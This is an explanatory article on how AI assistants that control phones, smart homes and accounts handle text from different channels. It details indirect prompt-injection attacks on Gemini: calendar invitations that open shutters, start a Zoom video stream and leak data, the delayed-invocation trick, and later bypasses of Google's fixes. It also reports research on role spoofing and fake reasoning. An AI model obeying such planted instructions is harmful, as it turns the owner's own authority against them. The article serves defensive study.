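# Trust and permissions across channels in AI assistants that control devices, calls and accounts

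## What do these assistants control, and what counts as a channel?

An AI assistant is software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. Early chatbots mostly just answered what a person typed and changed nothing outside the conversation. The assistants that now come with phones, or that people run on a machine at home, can also read messages, email and calendars, place calls, send texts, open apps and operate lights and locks. Each works on behalf of an owner, the person whose permissions it uses, but other people wrote much of what it reads. Most of the security problems with these assistants start because the same program can read a stranger's text message and send a command to the front-door lock.

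### How a language model comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't do anything to a phone by itself. The surrounding software combines the vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the owner's latest request and any data that seems relevant into one long text, called the context, which is the model's only input.

An assistant acts through tools, which are functions the model can request, such as one that lists today's events or one that opens a link. The software describes the available tools in the context. When the model's output contains a well-formed request for a tool, ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the usual pattern, in which the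 model turns a plain-language request into a plan and tools carry it out.

The result of a tool call enters the same context as the owner's request. Labels mark the source of each part, but they only work if the model follows them. The software around the model holds the permissions. It is already logged in to the owner's accounts, and it runs the tool calls the model makes unless someone has built in a further check.

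### Gemini on Android

Google's Gemini is a vendor-built assistant of this kind. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study done from outside Google, describes Gemini as it stood in early 2025. It was a hierarchy with an orchestrator at the top, a general-purpose model that breaks the owner's request into tasks and passes each task to an agent with its own tools. The calendar agent lists, creates, changes and deletes events. Other agents handle Gmail and Google Drive. The Google Home agent controls lights, thermostats and locks, and the Utilities agent opens apps and web addresses on the phone. Gemini also has two kinds of memory: the current conversation, and a longer-lasting store of things the owner asked it to save, together with information from the owner's files, mail and meetings.

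Google's design keeps the agents partly separate. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context is private. But each agent returns its output to the orchestrator, which needs it to answer the owner. If the calendar agent returns an event title that a stranger wrote, the stranger's words enter the context of the only component that can start other agents. Google has changed its models and defences since then, so this layout may not match the current product in every detail.

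Google's help pages list "Connected Apps" for mail, calendar, calls, text messages, WhatsApp, smart-home devices and more. Some work without any setup, including Utilities, though the owner can disconnect it, according to *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. An owner who turns off "Keep Activity" on an Android device loses most Connected Apps but keeps Utilities, Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, the ones that control the device or reach other people. On a few recent phones in the US and Korea, Gemini can also operate selected apps through the screen. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes this as a beta feature for booking rides and ordering food or groceries.

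### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own hardware, with a model they choose. Its central component is the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as a single long-running process that holds all the chat connections: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Phones and computers connect to the Gateway as "nodes" and provide commands that it can call. When a message arrives, the software runs a fixed cycle. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply streaming and storage.

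OpenClaw's *Nodes and media* describes node commands that can take photographs and video clips on a phone, record its screen, fetch its location, search contacts, read the calendar and, on Android, list notifications and act on them. Location is off by default, and the camera works only while the OpenClaw app is in the foreground. Searching or sending text messages requires both the phone's own permission and a separate entry in the Gateway's configuration. Adding a contact or calendar event also needs an explicit entry, but reading them doesn't.

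Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, put OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. They chose isolation because an installation on a personal computer has access, by default, to every local file, credential and service on it. Their description adds two features that Gemini's design, as Nassi and colleagues describe it, lacks. OpenClaw keeps the agent's persona, operating instructions and notes on its user in plain files, copies those files into the context on every turn, and lets the agent edit them. It also has a "heartbeat": every thirty minutes, by default, the Gateway prompts the model to work through a checklist, which may include the inbox. Outside text can therefore arrive when nobody has asked for anything. (In practice the heartbeats were buggy during the study, and a human often had to prompt the agent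 by hand.)

### Ways in and ways out

A channel is any route by which content reaches the assistant or an action leaves it. Channels include more than chat apps, and sorting them by direction is useful.

| Channel | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and speaker | Speech within range | Spoken answers |
| Notifications | Messages from chat, text and social apps | Replies |
| Email | Subjects and bodies from any sender | Drafts; in OpenClaw, sent mail |
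| Calendar | Event titles, including those in invitations | New, changed or deleted events |
| Shared files | File names and contents | Edits, where a tool allows them |
| Web | Pages and search results | Requests to an address, which can carry data |
| Phone calls | Nothing, in Gemini's Phone app | Outgoing calls |
| Smart home | Little that strangers write | Commands to lights, thermostats, locks |
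| Camera, screen, location | Images, recordings, position | Nothing directly |

The two-way channels deserve the most care because the assistant can receive a stranger's words and communicate on the owner's behalf through the same connection. Long-term memory belongs with them, although it doesn't look like a channel. Text saved there today comes back into the context next week, possibly with no sign of where it came from.

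The settings screen isn't always a good guide to what an assistant can read or do. Gemini's Messages connection can send texts but not read them, according to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. Incoming texts can still reach Gemini through notifications, which Utilities reads if the owner has granted access. Similarly, the Phone app can't accept or reject an incoming call, even though Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains how to let Gemini place calls and send texts from a locked phone.

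Channels do not stay separate on their own. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that, by default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat providers. A message received on Discord can therefore lead to one sent on WhatsApp. Cross-channel escalation happens when someone exploits such a link, using content in one channel to trigger powers that belong to another.

### "Read my notifications"

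An assistant takes in a lot of outside text during ordinary use, for example when the owner of an Android phone makes a harmless request to Gemini like "read my notifications."

1. The phone picks up the words and they become the newest part of the context. The owner supplied them, but the context already holds the rest of the conversation. If the owner asked about the week's meetings ten minutes ago, event titles from other people may still be there, so outside text can be present before Gemini fetches anything.
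2. The orchestrator matches the request to the notification tool and calls it. Nothing new comes in from outside.
3. The tool returns the waiting notifications. Here outside text enters in quantity: the bodies of messages, and also display names and group titles, which other people may have chosen.
4. The agent passes its output to the orchestrator. The same words now enter a second context, the one in which the model chooses tools.
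5. The model composes an answer and the phone speaks it. Google notes that Gemini summarises long messages unless the owner asks for the full text, so what the owner hears may be the model's rendering of a message. The answer then joins the conversation. Outside text has entered again, this time in the assistant's own words.
6. The owner says "reply saying sounds good", which is one of Google's sample requests. The model handles this new request, which carries the power to send a message, with everything from the earlier steps still in view.

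The visible steps follow Google's help page. The internal steps assume that notifications move through Gemini the way Nassi and colleagues describe for calendar data. This is an inference, but it has some support. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach got hostile notification text into Gemini's context, where the assistant treated it as useful. Google has since patched the flaw, and no attacker is known to have used it.

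In OpenClaw, step 6 depends on how the software trims old context. According to OpenClaw, the transcript of a conversation persists until the software compacts it into a summary, and a separate routine drops old tool results from the prompt to save space. A stranger's message may therefore eventually disappear from the context, or the summary may keep its gist but not its original wording.

### Indirect prompt injection

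Suppose one of those notifications contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. If the assistant follows it as though the owner had given it, that is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the assistant reads. The name comes by analogy from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user at the keyboard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this distinction but don't adopt it, and call both kinds prompt injections. The distinction matters for an assistant with an owner, because in the indirect case the owner is the victim and may never see the instruction.

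Restricting who can message the assistant doesn't keep out all adversarial instructions. *Prompt injection*, by OpenClaw's developers, states that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry them, even if only the owner can write to the agent.

Better models help. The same page cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which newer models have since replaced. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. But the developers also cite success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once human attackers adapt to them. A low average rate is little reassurance to someone whose assistant reads every incoming message and controls the locks, since an attacker can keep trying.

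### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write anywhere in its home directory, a system directory that also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

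The compiler worked as intended, and the permission check gave the correct result for what it tested. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, with no way to state which one it was using for a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone else gets it to use its legitimate powers for a purpose they were never meant to serve. That person need not be malicious, and Hardy doesn't claim that this user was.

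Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that wasn't the only sensitive file. The engineers added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Users would give the compiler the token for the file where they wanted the output, so a user without a token for the billing file couldn't direct output there.

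His account of when the code went wrong applies well to assistants. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, a program that reads notifications aloud is fairly safe until somebody lets it control the boiler.

The parallel has limits. Hardy's user was entitled to run the compiler and name an output file, but the sender of a text message has no right to control the recipient's phone. The compiler's actions were also fixed in advance, so a bad input could only change the target of one of them. A language model chooses its actions based on what it reads, so a bad input may change both the action and its target.

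### Three questions that come apart

A notification might appear under the name of the owner's sister, saying she will arrive early and asking for the boiler to be turned on now. The assistant needs to establish three things before acting on it.

The name shown in a text notification doesn't prove who wrote the text. Shapira and colleagues, whose agents took messages from their owners and from other people on the same chat server, make it a rule that displayed identity should not count as verified authority.

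Even perfect proof that the message came from the sister's phone doesn't establish that the sender may give orders. The owner may be glad to hear the sister's messages read aloud without ever having meant to let her control the heating.

Even if the owner wrote an instruction and had the authority to give it, they may not have approved the action, because they may not have meant the text as a command. A calendar entry that reads "cancel the gym" is a note to oneself, perhaps from last year. An owner can also approve an action based on false information. If an owner says "yes, tell her it's on" in response to a message that appears to come from their sister, they have approved the reply, but they have still been deceived if the sister never wrote.

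Systems often treat permission to message an assistant as permission to use everything it controls. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares all the authority delegated to it, and the developers advise people who don't trust one another to run separate gateways. That rule is workable for a small team, but in a household, a parent who lets a teenager message the assistant also gives the teenager access to whatever else it can reach, quite possibly including the parent's email.

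## How can a calendar invitation open a window or start a video call?

The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title, so a stranger can get text to an assistant that reads the owner's calendar without needing permission to message it. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues used invitations this way to make Gemini control devices in a flat, start a video call on a phone and send out the subject line of an email. They experimented only on their own accounts, but with the same product the public was using. Their published study documents cross-channel escalation in detail, showing how calendar text triggered actions in the smart home, browser and camera.

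### What the attacker needs

The attacker in the study knows the victim's email address and can send it an invitation, an email or a shared file. The attacker has no password, no access to the phone and no knowledge of how Gemini works internally. The attacker plants instructions in plain English in a title or subject line. Nassi and colleagues have ordinary people in mind as attackers, such as a burglar, a spouse or employer who wants to know where someone is, or an obsessive fan.

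The victim must also ask Gemini about their events, mail or files and, in most of the demonstrations, then send one more short reply. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because people make such requests several times a day. They expect later versions to require less from the victim. Some software, such as Apple's notification summaries, runs a model on incoming messages without the user asking. An attacker could also plant text in a public restaurant listing on Google Maps and wait for an assistant to read it, without needing anyone's email address.

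An invitation only works if it gets onto the calendar, which depends on a setting. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists options that include adding invitations from everyone and adding them only from known senders. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, a security director at Google, contends that the researchers had changed the default. The researchers replied that some of their attacks used an email subject or document title instead of an invitation.

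Sources outside Google disagree about which invitations Google Calendar adds by default. The Brown University help page *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (Oliveira, December 2025) gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes a default that adds events only from people the owner has dealt with before. Google may have changed the default, or it may vary by type of account.

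The dispute matters most for the smart-home attacks, which the researchers describe only with calendar titles. They also ran the Zoom attack and the email leak from an ordinary email, and no calendar setting stops attacks sent that way. Even for calendar invitations, a spouse or colleague would probably count as a known sender.

### How the title got from the calendar to the window

Google's rules for keeping Gemini's agents apart didn't stop the window attack.

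1. The attacker sends an invitation. Its title contains an instruction to open the window through Google Home when the owner next says something like "thanks".
2. The owner asks Gemini what is on this week, and the orchestrator calls the calendar agent.
3. The calendar agent fetches the events and returns them, with the attacker's title among them.
4. The agent's output enters the orchestrator's context. Gemini answers the question, and the window stays shut.
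5. The owner says "thanks". The orchestrator now has the planted instruction in view, calls the Google Home agent, and the window opens.

Nothing in this sequence broke Google's rules. The calendar agent never started another agent, and it shared only its output. The rules governed which component could make a call, and the right one made it, but they didn't cover whose words had led to the call. Google couldn't simply have stopped the calendar agent from returning titles, because an owner who asks about the week's events wants to hear them.

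The orchestrator was therefore a confused deputy, using the owner's authority over the window for someone who had none.

According to Wired, the demonstration in the Tel Aviv flat raised motorised shutters over four windows rather than opening the windows themselves. Raised shutters let people see in, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass. Gemini would presumably pass on a command to a window motor in the same way.

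### Why the action waited for "thanks"

The delay in step 5 got the attack past another safeguard. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had discovered both the safeguard and the way around it in late 2023 while testing Gemini, then called Bard. He reports in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that when Gemini processed content with planted instructions, it immediately called its flight, hotel and YouTube tools but not the Workspace tool, which could reach the owner's mail and documents. Rehberger concluded that Gemini withheld certain tools during any turn in which untrusted data arrived.

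The restriction lasted only for that turn, but the untrusted text stayed in the context. Rehberger therefore wrote an email that gave Gemini a task to carry out when the owner next made a request. He asked Gemini to retrieve the email and then sent another message. Gemini then searched his Google Drive for a document about cats and brought its text into the chat. This technique is called delayed tool invocation, because the planted instructions trigger an action only after a later, harmless reply from the user.

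The attack did little damage at the time. The document appeared only in its owner's chat, and Google had already closed a leak that might have let an attacker copy it. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another leak or if Google added tools that could make changes. By early 2025, Gemini could operate smart-home devices and open links on a phone.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar study, explains that they borrowed the technique because Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from starting an unrelated agent at once. They delayed the instruction until the owner unknowingly used a trigger word. "Thanks" is convenient because people say it without thinking, but some of the planted titles worked with almost any English word, and Wired describes a version in which the owner answers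 "no" when Gemini asks if there is anything else it can do.

### The five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort 14 outcomes into five classes according to how far the planted text reaches.

| Class | What the planted text does | Outcomes, with the researchers' risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers within one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
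| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves a false entry that affects later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Triggers another tool of the agent that read the text | Deleted or added calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different agent | Windows (critical), boiler (high), lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Video stream (critical), leaked email subject (critical), worm (critical), leaked meeting titles (very high), location (high), file download (medium) |

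Short-term poisoning is the first step in all the other attacks, and it can do harm without any tool. In one demonstration, Google Assistant, running on Gemini, read out a false medical result followed by abuse. In another, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied the link. Nassi and colleagues infer from the second case that the attack could be used for phishing, since an attacker could just as easily supply a link to a fake login page. They argue that people would be more inclined to trust such a link from their assistant than from a stranger's text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on anyone.

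Rehberger described the memory attack in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with planted text at the start and asked Gemini for a summary. The summary ended by offering to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini saved several false facts about him to its long-term memory, including that he was 102 years old. Gemini did show a notice that it had updated its memory. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low.

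For completeness, the calendar study includes using an invitation to plant a lasting memory, but the researchers hadn't managed this when the study came out. According to SafeBreach, their delayed instructions could trigger Gemini's other tools but never got it to save a memory or schedule a recurring action. Yair suspected that those features had a stricter check.

Tool misuse stays within one agent. For example, the owner asks to hear the week's events, and a later reply leads the calendar agent to delete one at random. Automatic agent invocation carries the attack from one channel to another, as in the window example. The researchers switched on the boiler in the same way. They rate the direct harm as modest but point out that an owner who is away might not notice for hours or days.

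### From the assistant into other apps

Gemini could start the Zoom call without a video-streaming tool because its Utilities agent could open a web address. On Android, an installed app can register to handle certain links, so a link to a Zoom meeting may open Zoom instead of a web page. After the owner asked about the calendar and then thanked Gemini, Gemini opened the attacker's meeting link, and Zoom joined the meeting and streamed the phone's video.

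At that point the attack had moved from Gemini to Zoom. Zoom had its own access to the camera, presumably because the owner had granted it for ordinary calls, and Gemini's limits did not apply to what Zoom did. Nassi and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement, after the security term for an intruder moving from one system to another. It worked only on Android, whose permissions let Gemini launch other apps.

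A tool that opens links can therefore do whatever any app on the phone will do when it receives a link, and that may change each time the owner installs an app. A reviewer who looked only at Gemini's list of tools would probably not have identified streaming the owner's camera to a stranger as a risk.

Links that open in the browser can do harm too. When the phone requests a page, the server receives the phone's IP address, which gives a rough location. The page can also start a download. The researchers demonstrated both.

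A web address can carry private data to an outside site. To leak the owner's meetings, the researchers sent two invitations. The first led Gemini to write a web address containing the titles of the day's events, and the second led it to open that address when the owner said "thanks". The resulting request delivered six meeting titles to a site that logged incoming requests. In the email version, text planted in one email's subject line led Gemini to send out another email's subject line. The researchers classify and score this as exfiltration of a user's emails, but the request they describe contained only a subject line, with no message text.

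Nassi and colleagues also describe a worm, a program that spreads itself from victim to victim. It would collect contacts from the victim's mail and send them to the attacker's server, and those contacts would then receive emails containing the same planted text. They argue that the email leak makes such a worm possible, but they didn't build one. A working worm would need to extract addresses reliably and get new messages sent, and leaking a subject line doesn't demonstrate either ability.

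### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate each outcome for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, and take the worst of the four ratings as its impact. They calculate likelihood by averaging six ratings, each from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. They then use a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk level.

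Almost all the attacks get the same ratings for likelihood:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree or similar skills
- opportunity: 3, because the attack works at any time
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker must know the victim's email address
- preparation: 3, for less than a day
- user interaction: 2, for a common request such as reading out events

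These add up to 15, an average of 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing is rated only "likely" because the victim also has to enter their details. Since likelihood barely varies, the differences in risk come mostly from impact. The window scores higher than the boiler mainly because the researchers treat a view into someone's home as a critical loss of privacy.

"Very likely" in this scheme means that an attack is easy to carry out. The researchers give no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether a planted title worked nearly every time or only after many attempts. The likelihood ratings also don't account for the calendar setting or whether the victim has any connected windows. Wen told Wired that malicious hackers hadn't exploited these flaws and that prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare". This is consistent with the researchers'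 ratings, because an easy attack can be rare if few people have tried it.

The study's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. But in its own list of 14 threats, four are critical, two very high and four high, which is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The 73% probably comes from the summary table, which has two columns for the video stream, one for each of two Gemini products. Counting both gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

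The claim of 14 demonstrated attacks needs a larger correction, because the researchers directly showed only 11. Memory poisoning came from Rehberger, the worm was argued for but not demonstrated, and phishing was an extension of the spam demonstration. Eight of the 11 score high or above, which is coincidentally also 73%. The overall finding is fairly robust too, since taking one point off every likelihood total would lower some scores but leave the same ten outcomes at high or above.

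### Google's first round of fixes

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met with the researchers in March. In June, it called the attack techniques "theoretical" in a statement for publication with the study. The word is odd because the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against the live product, but Google may have meant that nobody had used them on a real victim.

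In the statement, Google lists three main changes. It extended user confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data, actions across apps or control of devices. It tightened its handling of suspicious links, and it deployed classifiers, separate models that screen incoming content for malicious instructions. Google reports that it reran the original attacks, along with many variations, and that the defences held. The tests were internal, and Google gave no figures.

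These changes were part of a wider programme. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a Google post from that June, lists five layers of protection in Gemini: classifiers, security reminders to the model, removal of suspicious links, user confirmations and notices to users about blocked attacks. Nassi and colleagues say these protections were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

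Yair's later research for SafeBreach provided some outside evidence that the fixes worked, at least against the original technique. When he retried the old form of delayed invocation, Gemini refused every time. It also checked links against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and seemed to reject even approved addresses with parameters attached, a common way to put data into a link.

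Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that Google now required confirmation when Gemini opened links. In Yair's later test, though, Gemini opened an approved domain that redirected the phone to a Zoom meeting, and no confirmation appeared. He simulated the redirect on his own test phone and didn't alter the real website. Checking the first address doesn't help much if the phone then follows a redirect to a different one.

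### How hard would a bypass be?

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain with five defences in place: isolating the agents' contexts from one another, limiting chains of tool calls, screening inputs and outputs with fixed rules, asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside data, and comparing what the assistant does with and without that data. They judge that an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs (the processors used to train and run AI models), detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation to get past all five.

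On those assumptions, the likelihood falls from "very likely" to "unlikely". Six of the 14 outcomes are then rated medium risk, four low and four very low. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about a design, since nobody built and attacked the combined system.

A small change in one rating would also change the result. The six new ratings add up to 7, an average of 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely". If the attacker needed a single GPU instead of a cluster, or three weeks instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33 and the likelihood to "moderately likely". All six medium risks, including the window and the video stream, would then be high.

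The ratings may give the defences too much credit. The researchers report that Gemini already isolated its agents from one another when the calendar attack succeeded. They also give all five classes the same reduced likelihood, even though the defences cover some classes better than others. Their only defence against tool misuse is to require confirmation when one agent calls several tools in a single run of the model. In their demonstration, however, the deletion happened only after the owner's next reply, so a check limited to a single run might not have applied.

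The estimate covers the researchers' five defences together. Google's fixes were a different set, so bypassing them can't refute the estimate, but it does give some idea of how much effort it takes to get past a layered defence in practice. Yair reported such a bypass to Google on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement. According to SafeBreach, he worked out the new check by trial and error, then repeated most of the original outcomes through message notifications by faking the owner's consent. He knew Gemini far better than an ordinary attacker would, but he mentions neither GPUs nor inside knowledge of Google's defences in his account. Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers had mitigated these attacks too. In a later post on its defences, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

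## Why does the model mistake a stranger's text for its user's?

The software around a model can distinguish the owner's text from a tool's because it put both into the context. The model has to infer the source from the resulting text alone. Experiments in 2026 showed that models often get the source wrong, and that an outsider can cause this mistake by writing something that looks or sounds like a user's message.

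### How a conversation becomes one stream

Before a model can process the context, the software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. A set of formatting rules called the chat template puts a marker at the start of each message, then a word for the message's role, such as "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool", and another marker at the end. Reasoning models also have a role for their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

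If the markers were ordinary text, a stranger could write a text message that seemed to close the tool result and open a new message from the user. Developers have known about this weakness since the early days of ChatGPT, and modern templates address it by using special tokens as markers, which only the template can insert. If a stranger types the same characters, the software breaks them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives different input even though the characters look identical on a screen.

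A model could therefore always find the true role of a piece of text by looking back to the last real marker and reading the role word after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two layers can do this, and commercial models are far larger. But a model learns how to tell roles apart during training, and it may learn a less reliable method.

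### What the instruction hierarchy adds

Marking the roles doesn't settle which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Early models had learned to follow instructions but not to choose between them. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which Edelman and colleagues describe as a ranking of sources. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. If the user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request for a bank transfer, a model that follows the hierarchy summarises the email without making the transfer.

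The model learns the hierarchy from examples, and no code enforces it. The hierarchy also works only if the model correctly identifies the role each piece of text comes from. A model might recognise an instruction as tool output and obey it anyway, which would violate the hierarchy. Or it might mistake the instruction for the user's and obey it, as the hierarchy requires for user instructions. These failures look the same from outside but need different fixes.

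### Text that sounds like the user

To tell the two failures apart, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent roles internally in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built role probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token) and estimate which role the model has assigned to the text. They trained the probes on passages from the web, wrapping each passage in the markers for every role in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations.

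The researchers then took user messages from real conversations and put them inside tool markers. If markers determined the role, the probes should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. Across four open models, the probes gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. The models had assigned the text a role based more on how it sounded than on the real markers.

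The model's confusion about who wrote a command correlated with how often it obeyed. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it using 212 templates, some of which stated that the user had written what followed. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command least like user text and 70% when they scored it most like user text. Templates that named the user as the author made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by that score. Claiming that the user wrote the text, which anybody can do, made the model's internal representation of it more like that of user text.

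A second attack provides stronger evidence that style causes the failure. The researchers inserted fake reasoning written in the style of the model's own. This got six OpenAI models to answer harmful requests about 60% of the time, though they almost never answered the same requests without it. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to remove the characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as one that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

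Ye and colleagues used their probes on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, because a probe needs access to a model's internals. Nobody outside Google can run the same test on Gemini, so role confusion is a likely but unproven explanation for the calendar attacks on it.

The finding is a problem for assistants that read messages, because a text from a friend often sounds like someone giving an assistant instructions, while a web page or a weather report usually doesn't. A person might text "Can you turn the heating on before six?" to a partner or say the same words to an assistant. Neither research team tested ordinary household messages, but if models rely on style, these messages are among the hardest tool results to classify, even when nobody is attacking.

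### Fake structure and fake conversations

Ye and colleagues concentrated on style. Edelman and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found that models also rely on structure (the markers and layout around a message) and accept imitations of it. An attacker can type characters that resemble special tokens and follow them with a fake user message. The software correctly breaks up the imitation markers, but the model may still treat them as real. The researchers call impersonating the user this way role spoofing.

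One experiment tested the two kinds of cue separately by giving models a conversation and asking whether a quoted snippet came from a tool. In one version, the content was misleading but nothing imitated a marker. In the other, random web text filled every message, so only the fake markers could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost immune to misleading content but failed against fake markers. GPT-5.4 failed more often on content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show why an attack that imitates both cues works so widely.

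The researchers tested that combined attack in two settings. The first was a simple testbed of their own, with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In each trial, the user asked for something that required reading one tool result and then taking an action. The attacker could add text to that result to try to get the model to do a different one of the 24 tasks. Users asked for the same tasks, so the content of the attacker's task gave the model no reason to refuse it. Every task ended in a specific tool call, so the researchers could check which instruction the model had followed.

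The second setting was the workspace tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection. Many of its attack tasks look suspicious in themselves. One is to forward a security code to another address and then delete the email it came in. A model might refuse such a task even if its real user asked, so a refusal would not show whether it could recognise the user. The researchers therefore had a real user make the same requests directly, then divided the success rate of the injected requests by that of the direct ones.

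| Model | Simple testbed: attack success | AgentDojo: direct request | AgentDojo: injected request | Injected-to-direct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no result given | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
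| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | no result given | no result given | no result given |

The ratio is the right measure of impersonation because it accounts for how often a model carries out its real user's requests. Claude Opus 5 looks about twice as resistant as Gemini 3 Pro on injected requests alone, but it also refused or failed most requests from its real user. A request that seemed to come from the user carried roughly the same authority in both models. Opus 5's ratio of 103.6% doesn't show that it follows attackers more readily than users, because the difference from 100% is within the margin of error. The raw rate is still relevant to an owner who wants to know how much damage an attack might do, since a model that refuses dangerous requests more often does less harm.

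Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to show much resistance in the simple testbed, and that resistance disappeared in AgentDojo. The resistance may have depended on details of the simple testbed.

In these tests, the attacker could insert any text into the tool result, and the test software didn't escape it. Escaping means rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't pass for formatting. AgentDojo normally does this, and a product might too. Edelman and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the real special tokens were still there for the models to use, but it makes their figures not comparable with standard AgentDojo scores.

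They also tested escaping in a smaller follow-up. In AgentDojo's usual output format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format for tool results, and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks, the attack worked on both models, with ratios of 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can stop a particular attack on a particular model, but owners can't count on it. How Gemini's notification tool formats a message before the model reads it isn't public.

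### Training against one cue leaves the other

A vendor might respond by training models on examples of these attacks. Edelman and colleagues studied the effect of this training on a small two-layer model. They used artificial conversations in which some words were more common in user messages and others in tool results. Early in training, the model learned to infer a text's role from these words. It ignored fake markers, but an attacker could mislead it by putting user-like words in a tool result.

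The researchers then trained it on that attack, always giving the correct response as the target. The model learned to resist misleading words by relying on markers, but it didn't learn to tell real markers from fake ones. Fake structure had failed before this training but now worked. The combined attack worked throughout, with only a small drop at the end.

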